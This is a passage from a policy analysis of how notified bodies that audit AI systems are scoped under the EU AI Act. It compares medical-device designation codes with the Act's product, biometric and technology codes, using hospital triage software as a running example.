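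The codes cause clearer delays after designation. A body that wants another code must go through the whole designation process again. The European Commission found that bodies had made only nine such requests under the 2017 regulations, and that authorities had completed three. If an extension takes as long as the latest device designation, a body that hires good language-model testers would wait about two years before it could use them under a separate code for language models. Under the broad software code, it can assign them as soon as it has authorised them. This suggests that if AI auditors get narrow codes, they will also need a quick way to add one. That may be the most important lesson from the device rules, because AI changes every few months.

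### Emergency measures, extensions and the proposed reform

In 2022, about 90% of the certificates still valid under the old device directives were due to expire in 2023 or 2024, according to MDCG data in Medilink's *Transition to MDR*. Manufacturers that couldn't get new certificates in time would have to take products off the market.

In August 2022, MDCG's position paper *Transition to the MDR and IVDR* (2022) set out 19 measures to relieve the pressure. It attributed the problem to "multiple causes which require a mix of solutions" (quoted in RAPS, 2022). Casus Consulting (2022) explains that notified bodies could carry out hybrid audits, which combine a site visit with remote work, and that MDCG encouraged them to avoid duplicating work. MDCG also asked them to simplify their administration, and an EU health programme paid for a project to increase their capacity and prepare manufacturers.

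In December 2022 the European Commission also adopted rules that made re-assessments of notified bodies less frequent, which freed up time for both the bodies and the authorities. The regulations had required a complete re-assessment three years after notification and every fourth year after that, according to MDCG's *Designation, re-assessment and notification of conformity assessment bodies and notified bodies* (2022). The change was a sensible emergency measure, but it reduced oversight, because a re-assessment is one of the few occasions when outsiders check whether a body still has staff qualified for the codes it is designated under.

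Moving the deadlines brought greater relief. The Parliament and the Council had already delayed the device regulation by a year, to May 2021, because of the pandemic. In 2023 they gave manufacturers of existing devices until December 2027 for high-risk products and December 2028 for medium-risk ones, subject to conditions. They extended the diagnostics deadlines twice, in 2022 to dates between May 2025 and May 2027, and in 2024 to December 2027, 2028 and 2029, with the earliest deadline for the riskiest tests.

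The extensions kept products available, but they also let manufacturers wait. Team-NB welcomed the 2023 extension but warned that many manufacturers were still not applying in time. In December 2025, 48 of the 52 device bodies said manufacturers were asking to submit their technical documentation later than planned, and 20 of those said this affected more than half of their files. In the same survey, 22 bodies said fewer than a quarter of their clients with old certificates had moved all the relevant devices to the new rules. Late submissions make the shortage of auditors even harder to measure, because a file that arrives two years late looks much the same in the totals as one that waited two years for a reviewer.

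To cut repeated work, the December 2025 reform proposal would abolish the current five-year limit on device certificates. Notified bodies would review certificates periodically instead, which would spare them many full renewals. The proposal would also change the European Medicines Agency's support for the panels of experts that advise on some high-risk devices, and move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws. Under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, none of this takes effect until the Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

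The Commission can make some changes without them. On 5 May 2026 it adopted an implementing regulation meant to make notified bodies handle assessments more consistently, according to *EU MDR & IVDR Update* (2026), a guide for manufacturers by the consultancy I3CGLOBAL.

### One reviewer with every skill, or a team

Notified bodies worry that the AI Act will repeat this experience. Their association, Team-NB, argues in its *Contribution to the Call for Evidence*, sent to the Commission in October 2025, that assessments will need a great many staff if qualification requirements become "unnecessarily detailed". It wants authorities to build on existing designations. That would benefit its members, which are already designated, but their interest doesn't invalidate the concern about staff. How serious the staffing problem becomes depends partly on whether one person must meet all the requirements.

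Suppose a notified body has 60 reviewers, of whom 12 are qualified for medical imaging and 6 for generative AI. If people with one qualification are neither more nor less likely to have the other, an average of 60 × 12/60 × 6/60 = 1.2 reviewers would have both. There is about a one-in-four chance that nobody has both.

Suppose the body receives files for systems like the hospital triage software, and each reviewer works on one file at a time. If one person must hold both qualifications, the body can handle about one file at a time, and none when that person is away. If a team may combine them, each of the six generative AI specialists can work with someone who knows imaging, and the body can handle six files at a time.

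A third requirement might be experience of testing agents, which one reviewer in ten has. If this is independent of the other two requirements, the expected number of people who meet all three falls to 0.12, and the chance that nobody at the body does rises to almost nine in ten. The body can still review six files at once if each file goes to a team of up to three people who meet the requirements between them, because six people have each of the two rarer qualifications.

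| Requirements | Files at once if one person must meet them all | Files at once if a team may cover them |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | 12 | 12 |
| Imaging and generative AI | 1.2 | 6 |
| Imaging, generative AI and agents | 0.12 | 6 |

A body would need about 1,000 reviewers to expect two with all three qualifications, in line with MDCG's advice on codes. All the device and diagnostics bodies together have fewer than 5,000 people working on assessments. Under the team rule, a body with 60 reviewers would have more than enough.

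Real qualifications are correlated. An engineer who builds image-recognition models is more likely than most to have worked with generative models, so the overlap might be three people instead of one. If the imaging reviewers are mostly former radiographers, it might be zero. Teams also take more reviewer time than the table suggests, because each file occupies two or three people, who have to read some of the same documents and agree on a conclusion.

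Splitting the work creates another risk. Suppose rewording a referral letter makes the triage software miss a small bleed on the scan. The generative AI specialist may notice that the ranking changed without realising that it matters, while the imaging specialist may understand its importance but never think to change the wording. The device rules allow teams, but a list of the team's combined codes doesn't show whether its members talked to each other. A body could address this by having the two specialists design some of the tests together, which is much easier than finding one person with both qualifications.

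## Scoping by application: letting product specialists assess the AI

Under an application-based scope, an auditor who already knows lifts or medical devices also assesses the AI inside them. The EU has built much of the AI Act's scope system on this idea. Notified bodies and governments still disagree about how strongly an auditor's knowledge of a product indicates knowledge of AI.

### What a product specialist can judge

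The harm an AI system does depends heavily on where people use it. Suppose a model that looks for bleeding on head scans catches 95% of bleeds and wrongly flags 5% of scans without one. In a screening programme where 1% of people have a bleed, 10,000 scans would produce 95 correct alarms, 495 false alarms and 5 missed bleeds. In an emergency department where 20% have one, the same number of scans would produce 1,900 correct alarms, 400 false alarms and 100 missed bleeds.

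A laboratory that measured only the model's accuracy would report the same two percentages for both settings, so someone has to know which problem to look for in each. In screening, five out of six alarms are false, so doctors may stop taking them seriously. In the emergency department, the bigger worry is the 100 people whose bleeds the model missed.

An auditor can't check several of the AI Act's requirements without this kind of knowledge. Training data must be sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, so the auditor of a medical system needs to know what sort of patients it will be used on. The Act also requires human oversight, and an auditor new to medicine might simply look for a stop button. Shutting off usually makes a gas heater safe, but it can kill a patient on a ventilator. MDCG (2025) and the AI Board warn in their guidance document MDCG 2025-6 that a highly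 autonomous surgical system shouldn't allow staff to intervene at critical points if that would leave the patient at risk.

The other advantage is that notified bodies for devices, lifts and toys already exist, and authorities have examined their independence and procedures. A laboratory that tests language models would have to build most of this from nothing.

The assumption that a product specialist can learn a new type of model is plausible for image classifiers, because the classifiers' main weaknesses, such as unrepresentative scans or a badly chosen threshold, resemble those of other diagnostic tests. It is less plausible for language models, because nothing in a reviewer's experience with older devices would suggest checking whether rewording a letter changes the ranking.

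### The product and biometric codes

The European Parliament and Council added a list of codes to the AI Act in July 2026. Each code beginning with AIP stands for one EU product law, which the list identifies only by its position in the Act's first annex, so readers have to look up what the code covers. The three codes beginning with AIB are for biometric systems.

| Code | AI systems covered |
|---|---|
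| AIP 0102 | Toys |
| AIP 0103 | Recreational boats and personal watercraft |
| AIP 0104 | Lifts |
| AIP 0105 | Equipment for explosive atmospheres |
| AIP 0106 | Radio equipment |
| AIP 0107 | Pressure equipment |
| AIP 0108 | Cableways |
| AIP 0109 | Personal protective equipment |
| AIP 0110 | Gas appliances |
| AIP 0111 | Medical devices |
| AIP 0112 | In vitro diagnostics |
| AIB 0201 | Remote biometric identification |
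| AIB 0202 | Biometric categorisation |
| AIB 0203 | Emotion recognition |

The AIP codes are far broader than the codes in device law. AIP 0111 covers every medical device with high-risk AI, from a pacemaker to the hospital triage software. It can be this broad because it is only a reference to device law, where a body's existing codes still limit which devices it may assess. A body with AIP 0111 but without MDA 0315, the device code for software, couldn't assess the triage software.

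A product code doesn't mean that all AI in the product needs outside assessment, either. The 2026 amendment clarified that AI used only for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. In a lift, the high-risk rules would cover software that stops the doors from closing on someone, but normally not software that shortens the wait.

The numbering starts at 0102 because an earlier draft gave AIP 0101 to machinery, which was then first in the annex. The final law moved machinery to Section B of the annex, which lists products whose own laws have to incorporate the AI requirements. The Commission must add such requirements to the Machinery Regulation. They must take effect by 2 August 2028 and protect people to the same degree as the AI Act.

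A notified body will therefore examine a warehouse robot under machinery law, without needing an AI Act designation. It won't need the Act's technology codes either, so its notifying authority will have to find another way to check that it understands the robot's vision model. Machinery now comes closer to a purely application-based scope than any other product in the annex's original Section A.

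The biometric codes are application-based in a looser sense, because they name a function and leave the setting open. A body with code AIB 0203 may assess emotion recognition whether the system analyses callers' voices or shoppers' faces. Biometric systems also have no older product law, so the EU has no established group of specialist bodies to use, and the practical argument for product-based scope doesn't apply.

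### Assessing AI under an existing designation

Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, AI in a regulated product goes through that product's own assessment procedure. In question 27 of their guidance, MDCG and the AI Board apply this rule to an emergency triage system that is a medical device. A system solely for biometric categorisation follows the AI Act's own procedure instead.

Device law also lets the notified body examine the technical documentation for only a representative sample of class IIa and IIb devices before it issues a certificate, and MDCG confirms that this applies to medical AI. Suppose a company makes the triage software and a simple calculator app, both in class IIa. If the body treats all stand-alone software as one category, it might review only the calculator's file before certifying both.

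For the products it does examine, the body must check compliance with the AI Act as well as with device law. It can ask for access to the training, validation and testing data, and it must run its own tests if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. The Commission's draft of the 2026 amendment removed the references to these powers. BSI (2026), which runs a notified body for medical devices, objected that biased or incomplete data might then go undetected, and the final law kept the powers. Product specialists therefore have to examine the data and the model as well as the finished product.

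The amended Article 43(3) lets sector bodies do this work before they have an AI Act designation, provided their authority checked their compliance with four of the Act's requirements for notified bodies as part of their existing designation. Three of these requirements mainly concern independence, impartiality and professional integrity, and product laws have similar rules on these subjects.

The fourth, Article 31(11), requires a notified body always to have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant types of AI system, data and data computing, and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It also requires the body to be able to judge outsiders' work. The legal staff matter because the AI Act protects fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination, as well as safety. Unlike device law, Article 31(11) sets no minimum number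 of years' experience, so authorities have considerable freedom to decide what is enough.

Sector bodies that use this route must apply for an AI Act designation by 28 January 2028. The article that sets this deadline doesn't say when the temporary power ends. A recital describes the power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which suggests that it ends at about the time of the deadline.

On that reading, the power would end before 2 August 2028, when the AI requirements for regulated products start to apply. A body that applied on the last day would have 187 days to obtain its designation before then. The most recent device designation took about four times as long. The AI Act's procedure should be quicker because it doesn't require a joint assessment with experts from other member states. Still, a body that waits until January 2028 is taking a considerable risk.

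### Do device bodies already know enough about AI?

The least burdensome option was to treat AI as another kind of medical software. Team-NB's April 2025 position paper, *European Artificial Intelligence Act*, supported extending the existing software codes to cover the AI Act's additional requirements. The association feared that a separate AI designation would take too long to produce enough notified bodies. It pointed out that medical device notified bodies had been assessing AI for years and expected the remaining difficulties to be administrative and legal.

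That expectation is hard to reconcile with the paper's own list of new tasks, which includes examining training data, running additional tests and sometimes reading source code. Team-NB also worries about where notified bodies will find independent datasets for their tests. A body that has so far relied on manufacturers' test reports would need people who can design a test, and redefining a code won't supply them. Some bodies probably do have experience with AI, especially in medical imaging, but the software codes don't show which ones.

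France wanted to remove the AI Act's separate codes for medical devices and diagnostics (AIP 0111 and AIP 0112), according to the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a collection of national comments on the draft amendment. France argued that device law already had two software codes for devices and two for diagnostics, and that these were evidence of the bodies' competence. It said removing the AI Act codes would reduce paperwork without changing the level of competence required.

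Removing AIP 0111 would itself have lost little information, since the code only refers to device law. The larger risk was losing the use of the technology codes. The AI Act combines these with a product or biometric code, and without a product code for medical devices, there might have been nothing to combine them with. The authority would then have had to rely on software codes that are the same for a fixed formula and a language model.

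Germany asked for the whole list to be deleted, because most product laws leave such codes to separate documents. Sweden said device bodies already had long queues and lacked competence, and it feared similar bottlenecks under the AI Act.

BSI took a stricter view of what an existing designation shows. It argued that authorities had assessed device bodies on whether their staff could assess medical devices, not on the AI skills that the new law requires. But it asked authorities to treat AI designation as an extension of scope. They would accept the existing evidence on independence and procedures and examine only the AI-specific skills, including those behind the new codes and the ability to assess datasets.

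I find no easy answer to BSI's point in the final text of Article 43(3).

The article still requires evidence from the existing designation, and an authority that assessed a device body in 2019 is unlikely to have recorded much about the body's knowledge of AI. A strict authority might let very few bodies use the temporary route, while a lenient one might accept general software experience. Notified bodies in neighbouring countries could then face different tests for the same work.

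Both organisations have a commercial interest. Team-NB's members would have kept their market without a new examination of their staff. BSI says it is already investing in AI expertise, so a check on AI skills could give it an advantage over less prepared rivals. Extending its scope would also spare it much of what a newcomer has to prove. But BSI's claim about the old designations doesn't depend on its motives, because authorities began designating bodies under the current device law five years before the AI Act existed.

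The final law is closer to BSI's position than to France's. It keeps both medical codes and requires an AI designation, but it lets bodies reuse existing documents and, where the product law provides for it, submit a single application. After the Parliament and the Council agreed on the amendment, Team-NB acknowledged that a new designation might be unavoidable. It expected that designation procedures might be unable to start before early 2027, leaving less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices.

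Product law may still replace more of the AI Act's requirements. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit particular requirements because a product law already protects people at least as well. For medical devices, that level of protection may be easier to show for quality management than for training data, since MDCG notes that device law doesn't explicitly address risks specific to AI.

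### Private reviewers in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used private reviewers with product-based scopes since the late 1990s. Its third-party review programme covers medical devices that reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The programme excludes the riskiest devices. The FDA recognises each review organisation for particular device types. A manufacturer can send its application to one of these organisations, which reviews it and recommends a decision. The FDA then has 30 days to make the final decision.

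Manufacturers have used the programme for only a small share of their applications. One drawback was that the FDA didn't fully rely on the private organisations' reviews, even though it had recognised these organisations for the relevant device types. Its staff routinely reviewed the files again, which reduced the time saved. In 2017 the agency committed to working towards ending these routine repeat reviews.

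That is weak evidence against product-based scope, because the FDA may have been cautious for other reasons and the programme wasn't designed to test knowledge of AI. The FDA could catch a poor review before the device reached patients. In the EU, however, the notified body issues the certificate itself and no agency routinely repeats its work, so a scope that overstates a body's competence can do more damage.

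### Shared models and systems without a product

Product-based scope works less well when several products share a model. Imagine that the language model in the triage software also runs a talking toy and a lift's emergency intercom, and that all three products need outside assessment. Three notified bodies would assess them, under AIP 0111, AIP 0102 and AIP 0104. Suppose an update makes the model more likely to ignore the end of a long message. The toy specialist, who tests short sentences, would probably miss this. The device specialist might notice that the software had overlooked a symptom on page four of a letter, but would have no duty to tell the body assessing the lift. The three bodies would also repeat some of each other's work.

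The AI Act deals with part of this problem by requiring contracts. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendment adds fines for breaking this rule. The triage company can therefore get information about the model for its notified body, but the body still needs someone who can judge whether it is adequate.

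Different authorities also supervise the model and the product. The AI Office is responsible for systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models, but not if those systems are regulated products. A device body would still assess the triage software even if the model's developer had made it.

Some products belong to more than one category. An app that diagnoses depression from a patient's face and voice could be both a medical device and an emotion recognition system. Under the amended Act, it goes through the medical device procedure. The body that assesses it may have excellent psychiatric advice but know little about how reliably a model analyzes faces.

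A general-purpose assistant may have no particular application. A nurse could paste twenty referral letters into the assistant and ask which patient to see first. It would then do much the same job as the triage software, but if its developer never intended it for medical use, device law wouldn't require an assessment and no product code would apply.

If another company turns the assistant into a high-risk triage product, that company becomes the provider and needs an assessment. The original developer must normally help by supplying documentation, explaining known failures and giving access for testing. This duty does not apply if the developer has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The new provider's notified body might then have to assess the product with little help from the people who know the underlying system best.

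## Scoping by technique, and how the EU list combines it with product codes

Under a technique-based scope, an auditor who knows one way of building AI systems may assess systems built that way in any product. The notified body for a hospital triage product built on another company's model has to know how such models fail, and most of that knowledge has little to do with hospitals. Annex XIV of the AI Act, the EU's list of codes for AI auditors, includes eight technology codes as well as product and biometric codes.

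### What carries over from one product to another

The way developers build a system determines many of its likely faults and the best ways to find them. An image-recognition model learns from example pictures, so it may rely on something in the background instead of the object it should recognise. A tester can check for this by covering parts of the picture, changing the brightness or comparing results from different cameras. These checks work for head scans as well as for lift-door cameras. In a system of hand-written rules, the more likely fault is that two rules contradict each other, so the tester traces which rules apply to unusual inputs.

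To test a language model that ranks patients by their referral letters, a tester might reword each of 200 letters in five ways without changing the medical content. Suppose 30 of the 200 patients move more than ten places in the queue when the wording changes. The tester could run almost the same test on messages to a lift's emergency intercom. But product knowledge is still needed to confirm that the new versions mean the same as the originals, and to judge which of the 30 changes could hurt a patient.

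The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the codes, also treats some risks as specific to AI, including bias, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, argue that the AI Act neglects such risks by relying on the assessment procedures in product laws. They work for Germany's national accreditation body, which could gain work from separate checks of AI competence, although they don't write on its behalf. They base their argument on legal texts, so readers can't tell from it how often product specialists miss such risks in practice.

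### Who finds which faults

A 2018 US study of models that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays offers some evidence for scoping by technique. The researchers trained a separate model to recognise which hospital system an image came from, and it was almost always right. Pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than at another, so a pneumonia model could score well partly by recognising the hospital. A radiologist who compared the model's answers with the diagnoses would have had little reason to suspect this, but someone who knew that image models can rely on such clues would have tested for it. However, the research team included doctors, so the finding can't be credited to technique specialists alone.

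A project from the 1990s, however, suggests that auditors need to know the application domain. A program that learned rules from patient records concluded that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, but doctors knew that it arose because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives. Software that used this rule to decide whom to admit might have sent home some of the patients in most danger. A machine-learning specialist who checked the program against further records from the same hospitals would have found the same pattern and no error.

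Each kind of knowledge can therefore expose a fault that the other would probably miss. But these cases involve researchers studying models, so they don't show how two groups of auditors would compare. A fair comparison would require planting known faults in several systems, giving the systems to device reviewers, AI testers and mixed teams, and counting the faults each found. The EU's list doesn't appear to be based on such a comparison. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which contained the first draft of the list, had no impact assessment because the Commission considered the changes technical. Apart from consultations, the Commission relied mainly on its own internal analysis.

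### The eight technology codes

The technology codes begin with AIH. The H stands for horizontal, because the codes apply across products. Annex XIV doesn't define the techniques it names, so the examples in this table follow ordinary usage.

| Code | Systems covered | Example | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIH 0101 | Symbolic AI, expert systems, search and optimisation | A program that applies doctors' written rules to symptoms | Two rules conflict |
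| AIH 0201 | Machine learning on structured data | A model that predicts sepsis from a table of blood results | Missing values distort the prediction |
| AIH 0202 | Machine learning on signals and audio | A heart-rhythm monitor | A new sensor adds noise |
| AIH 0203 | Machine learning on text | A program that sorts letters by medical specialty | It misreads "no sign of bleeding" |
| AIH 0204 | Machine learning on images and video | A camera that detects people in a lift doorway | Poor light hides a person |
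| AIH 0205 | Systems that learn from their environment, unless AIH 0401 covers them | A gas heater's controller that learns by trial and error | It finds a harmful shortcut to its target |
| AIH 0301 | Generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models | A program that drafts discharge letters | It invents a diagnosis |
| AIH 0401 | Other emerging technologies, including agents | Software that books medical tests | It repeats a booking after an error message |

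In symbolic AI, people write knowledge as rules or logical statements, and the program draws conclusions from them. An expert system does this for a specialist field. Search and optimisation programs compare many possible solutions, such as routes or timetables, and pick the one that scores best. In machine learning, the program finds patterns in examples. Generative AI produces new text, images or other content.

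A system that learns from its environment usually uses reinforcement learning, in which it tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a reward. The wording of AIH 0205 might also cover a system that keeps learning after it is sold. The auditor would then have to judge how the system could change after it is tested.

Only some of these codes describe a technique. AIH 0201 to 0204 sort machine-learning systems by the type of data they process, whatever the algorithm. A simple statistical formula, a decision tree and a large neural network all get AIH 0201 if they learn from tables of patient data. Conversely, developers use the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, for text, images and sound, so three systems with nearly the same design could get three different codes.

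Sorting by data suits much of an auditor's work. An auditor who tests image models has to know how cameras differ, how people label pictures, and which changes to a picture shouldn't affect the answer. Little of this depends on the algorithm. The algorithm matters more when the auditor has to explain a result. In a small decision tree, the auditor can follow each step from a patient's age to the final score. A neural network may combine millions of numbers, so the auditor needs indirect methods, such as changing one input at a time and watching the score. A body that has only assessed decision trees could hold AIH 0201 and accept a neural network for assessment.

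The remaining four codes use four other criteria. AIH 0101 depends on how a system represents knowledge or searches for an answer, AIH 0205 on how it learns, AIH 0301 on what it produces or which kind of model it uses, and AIH 0401 largely on how new the technology is. One system can easily meet several of these criteria. The drafters wrote exclusions into the list to handle some overlaps, but these exclusions cause problems for agents.

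### From the Commission's draft to the final list

The Commission's draft of November 2025 contained 31 codes, and the final list has 22.

| Part of the list | Draft of November 2025 | Final list of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 12 codes | 11 codes |
| Biometrics | 9 codes | 3 codes |
| Symbolic AI | 2 codes | 1 code, which also covers search and optimisation |
| Machine learning by type of data | 4 codes | 4 codes |
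| Learning from the environment | 1 code | 1 code |
| Generative AI | 2 codes | 1 code |
| Agents | 1 code of their own | 1 code, shared with other emerging technologies |

The biggest cut was in the biometric codes. The draft had separate versions of each code for systems meant for EU institutions, for police, immigration and asylum authorities, and for everyone else. Those distinctions had little to do with technical skill, since a face-recognition system works in much the same way for a police force as for a shop.

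Merging the two symbolic codes also removed little detail. One covered expert systems and other systems that reason from encoded knowledge, while the other covered "logic-based AI systems", a description that also fits many expert systems.

Merging the generative codes lost more information. The draft had one code for systems that generate a single type of content and another for multimodal systems, which combine types such as text and images. Now a body that has tested only text chatbots can get the same code as one that has tested models on medical scans. The draft wouldn't have reliably separated these two bodies, though, because its multimodal code also included systems based on general-purpose models, some of which handle only text.

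Most of this rewriting happened before March 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2026), a negotiating draft dated 5 March, already had the eight technology codes in almost their final wording. The previous draft had given agents their own category, and Austria had objected to it.

In a collection of comments that the Council of the EU circulated on the same day, Austria wanted to reorganise the technology codes under three headings: symbolic approaches, "subsymbolic" approaches (usually meaning systems that learn patterns instead of following written rules), and combinations of the two and anything else that might emerge. It argued that the list shouldn't include agentic AI, because agentic AI can consist of one or several techniques but isn't itself a category of technology.

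The negotiators kept the Commission's basic structure but replaced the heading "Agentic AI" with "Emerging AI technologies". The timing suggests Austria's comment had some influence, though the documents don't explain the change. The new heading leaves room for future techniques, as Austria had wanted, but agents are still on the list.

### Where an agent belongs

Austria was right that agents don't share a technique. One agent might reorder hospital supplies by following written rules, and another by using a language model to choose what to buy. Both can act for hours without human involvement, but an engineer who understands one might not understand the other.

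But the codes exist to show what an auditor can do, and testing agents takes skills that testing a model's answers doesn't, such as tracing a mistake through a long sequence of actions. In the proposal, the European Commission itself wrote of the "unique challenges posed by agentic AI" when it described the AI Office's future work. Medical device law offers a precedent, since sterile devices get a separate code in addition to the code for their purpose, even though being sterile isn't a technology either. Austria's objection therefore supports treating agency as an extra characteristic of a system rather than leaving it out.

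The final text of AIH 0401 covers "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". This wording is awkward because the most common kind of new agent is based on a general-purpose model, and AIH 0301 expressly covers systems based on such models.

If falling under AIH 0301 excludes an agent from AIH 0401, a body could assess that agent without holding any code for agents. By the same logic, an agent that follows written rules would belong under AIH 0101. AIH 0401 would then cover hardly any agents, and the words "including Agentic AI" would have almost no effect. Courts generally try to avoid interpretations that make part of a law pointless.

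The drafters named agents in AIH 0401, but treating it as the only code for agents would let a body that had tested only rule-based agents accept an agent based on a language model without showing any knowledge of language models. That reading is also hard to reconcile with AIH 0301, which has no exception for agents.

An agent based on a general-purpose model probably needs both codes. In AIH 0401, the phrase "not covered by other codes" describes technologies, not whole systems. AIH 0301 covers the generative model, but no code other than AIH 0401 covers the ability to plan and carry out actions. This interpretation also fits the list's stated purpose of ensuring that notified bodies are fully competent for the systems they assess. Still, it is a charitable reading of the drafting, and an authority could reasonably disagree.

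The wording is circular for agents that learn by trial and error. AIH 0205 excludes any system that AIH 0401 covers, and AIH 0401 covers only technologies that other codes, including AIH 0205, don't. The explicit mention of agents favours AIH 0401, but then the body wouldn't need AIH 0205, the code for the way the agent learned. The Commission's draft avoided this problem because its AIH 0205 excluded agentic AI and its AIH 0401 covered only agentic AI.

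The annex also doesn't define an agent. The Act's definition of an AI system, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIV* displays with the codes, covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy". Software that recommends a blood test and software that orders one both fit this definition. An authority has to decide whether software is an agent if it orders a single test, or only if it carries out several steps.

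The catch-all wording creates a further risk. A body might earn AIH 0401 in 2027 by showing that it can test agents. If developers invent an unrelated technique in 2029, the body could argue that its code covers that technique too, at least until the Commission adds a new code.

### Whether a body needs a matching pair of codes

The product and biometric codes are called "vertical" and the technology codes "horizontal". In a recital, the European Parliament and Council explain that the horizontal codes "can be applied in conjunction with" the vertical ones. A recital doesn't create a duty by itself, and "can" permits combining the codes but doesn't require it. Under the annex, applicants are to use the lists when they specify which types of AI system they want to assess. Neither the annex nor the amended articles on designation state that a body needs one code from each list for every system.

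Even so, the more natural reading is that a body needs both codes. A body may assess only the types of AI system within its designation, and a medical device that analyses images belongs to two of the listed types, AIP 0111 for medical devices and AIH 0204 for images. If the product code were enough, the technology codes would have no practical effect. The annex doesn't say whether a body assessing a system that uses several techniques needs a code for each of them or only for the main one. MDCG's explanatory note answers such questions for medical devices. In November 2025, the Commission was preparing guidelines on the competences and designation of AI Act bodies, which would be a sensible place to answer them for AI.

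The 14 vertical codes and 8 horizontal codes make 112 possible pairs (14 × 8), and a body that wanted to cover them all would apply for only 22 codes. Some pairs will rarely matter, since few companies are likely to build remote face recognition from hand-written rules. The Commission's draft would have allowed 210 pairs (21 × 10).

The saving comes with a loss of information. A body might hold codes for medical devices, lifts, image recognition and generative AI, though its image specialists have worked only on medical scans and its generative AI specialists only on lift intercoms. The codes would nominally cover all four pairs of product and technique, even though the body has no experience with image recognition in lifts or generative AI in medical devices.

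This gap widens as a body adds codes. With three vertical and three horizontal codes, it has to demonstrate six kinds of competence, but its scope covers nine pairs. With all 22 codes, it demonstrates 22 kinds and covers 112 pairs. An authority could ask for evidence on each pair, but that would bring back the staffing problem that separate codes avoid. It makes more sense to accept that some knowledge transfers and to require the body to put a product specialist and a technique specialist on the same team.

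### One AI designation for several product laws

Article 28(8) of the amended Act takes the idea of transferable knowledge further by letting a body designated under several of the listed product laws apply only once for designation under the AI Act. The AI designation then applies to all of those laws. A notified body for both medical devices and lifts wouldn't have to prove its knowledge of AI separately to each sector's authority. A body designated only for medical devices would still have no right to assess lifts.

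Under the sentence, AI competence carries over between sectors, while product competence remains tied to one. Suppose the body has earned AIH 0204 through its work on medical scans and now has to assess a lift with a camera that stops the doors from closing on people. Its image specialists would know how to check the training pictures, vary the lighting and choose test cases that the model hadn't seen. They might not think of a dusty lens, a child's hand at the edge of the door or the fraction of a second in which the doors must stop. The body's lift specialists should, provided they help to design the tests.

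The Commission's draft allowed a single application in some cases but didn't include this sentence. It was in the Council's second compromise text by February 2026, and Belgium asked for it to be deleted. Belgium's authorities expected each sector's authority to decide which AI work a body could do in that sector. A single application for all sectors would need a central authority to coordinate the sectors, and Belgium pointed out that not every member state would have one. Ireland asked how one application could work when a body used different assessment procedures for different products.

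These objections are mainly administrative, but Belgium's preferred arrangement also has an advantage in assessing competence. A lift authority could accept a body's general knowledge of image models and still ask whether anyone there had tested a door camera. Under the adopted text, that question might never come up. But separate examinations would make the body prove the same basic knowledge of machine learning in every sector.

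The rule also fits poorly with the codes. Suppose a body is designated for medical devices and lifts but lists only AIP 0111, the code for medical devices, in its AI application. Under Annex XIV, the codes limit its designation, so it couldn't assess AI in lifts. But Article 28(8) applies its AI designation to every listed product law under which it is designated, including the one on lifts. The cautious solution is for the body to list both product codes and for the authority to check both. It is also unclear whether a body that obtained its lift designation a year later could immediately assess AI in lifts. Article 28(8) can be read to allow this, but nobody would then have considered whether the body's AI skills suited lifts.

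### Coding the triage software under the AI Act

The hospital triage software is a medical device, so its product code under the AI Act is AIP 0111. Its technology codes depend on how the company built it. The device code for software, MDA 0315, doesn't show this. Each version in this table would have the same product and device codes.

| Version of the triage software | Likely technology codes |
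|---|---|
| Expert system that ranks patients by rules | AIH 0101 |
| Machine-learning model that uses a table of symptoms and blood results | AIH 0201 |
| Separate machine-learning models for letters and scans, without generative AI | AIH 0203 and AIH 0204 |
| General-purpose model that reads letters and scans and ranks patients | AIH 0301 |
| The same general-purpose model, which also books tests | AIH 0301 and AIH 0401 |

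A program with very simple rules might not count as AI, because the Act's definition requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs. The manufacturer could then sell it as ordinary medical software, without any AI Act codes.

The hospital uses the version in the last row. AIH 0301 should lead the notified body to someone who knows language models. If the authority accepts that both codes apply, AIH 0401 should also lead it to someone who knows how to test agents. This is a clear improvement on the device codes.

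The codes for text and images don't apply to that version, even though it reads letters and scans, because they belong to a category that excludes generative AI and general-purpose AI systems. If the company added a separate image-recognition model to process the scans first, AIH 0204 might apply to that model. The body needs no image code when the general-purpose model reads the scans itself.

The triage software's final codes are therefore AIP 0111, AIH 0301 and probably AIH 0401, and MDA 0315 under device law. None of these codes requires a reviewer who has tested software on a head scan, so the notified body has to notice that need itself when it puts the team together.

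## Scoping by risk: the kind of harm and the depth of assessment

The EU's product and technology codes describe the system an auditor assesses. A risk-based scope instead limits either the kinds of harm the auditor may examine or how demanding its assessments may be.

An auditor can understand a kind of harm well but lack the skills to assess a system in depth, or the reverse. A group of virologists may be excellent at judging whether a chatbot's answers would help someone make a pathogen, but not know how to examine the model's internal workings. A security laboratory that can take a chip apart may know no virology. If both were scoped only for "high-risk systems", clients couldn't tell from the scope which one to hire.

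### What carries over when the harm stays the same

Methods for finding discrimination only partly carry over from one product to another. Suppose 200 women and 200 men arrive at a hospital with heart attacks, and the triage software puts 40 of the women and 20 of the men in the slow queue. An auditor who has compared error rates in hiring software would know how to produce these figures and test whether the gap could be due to chance.

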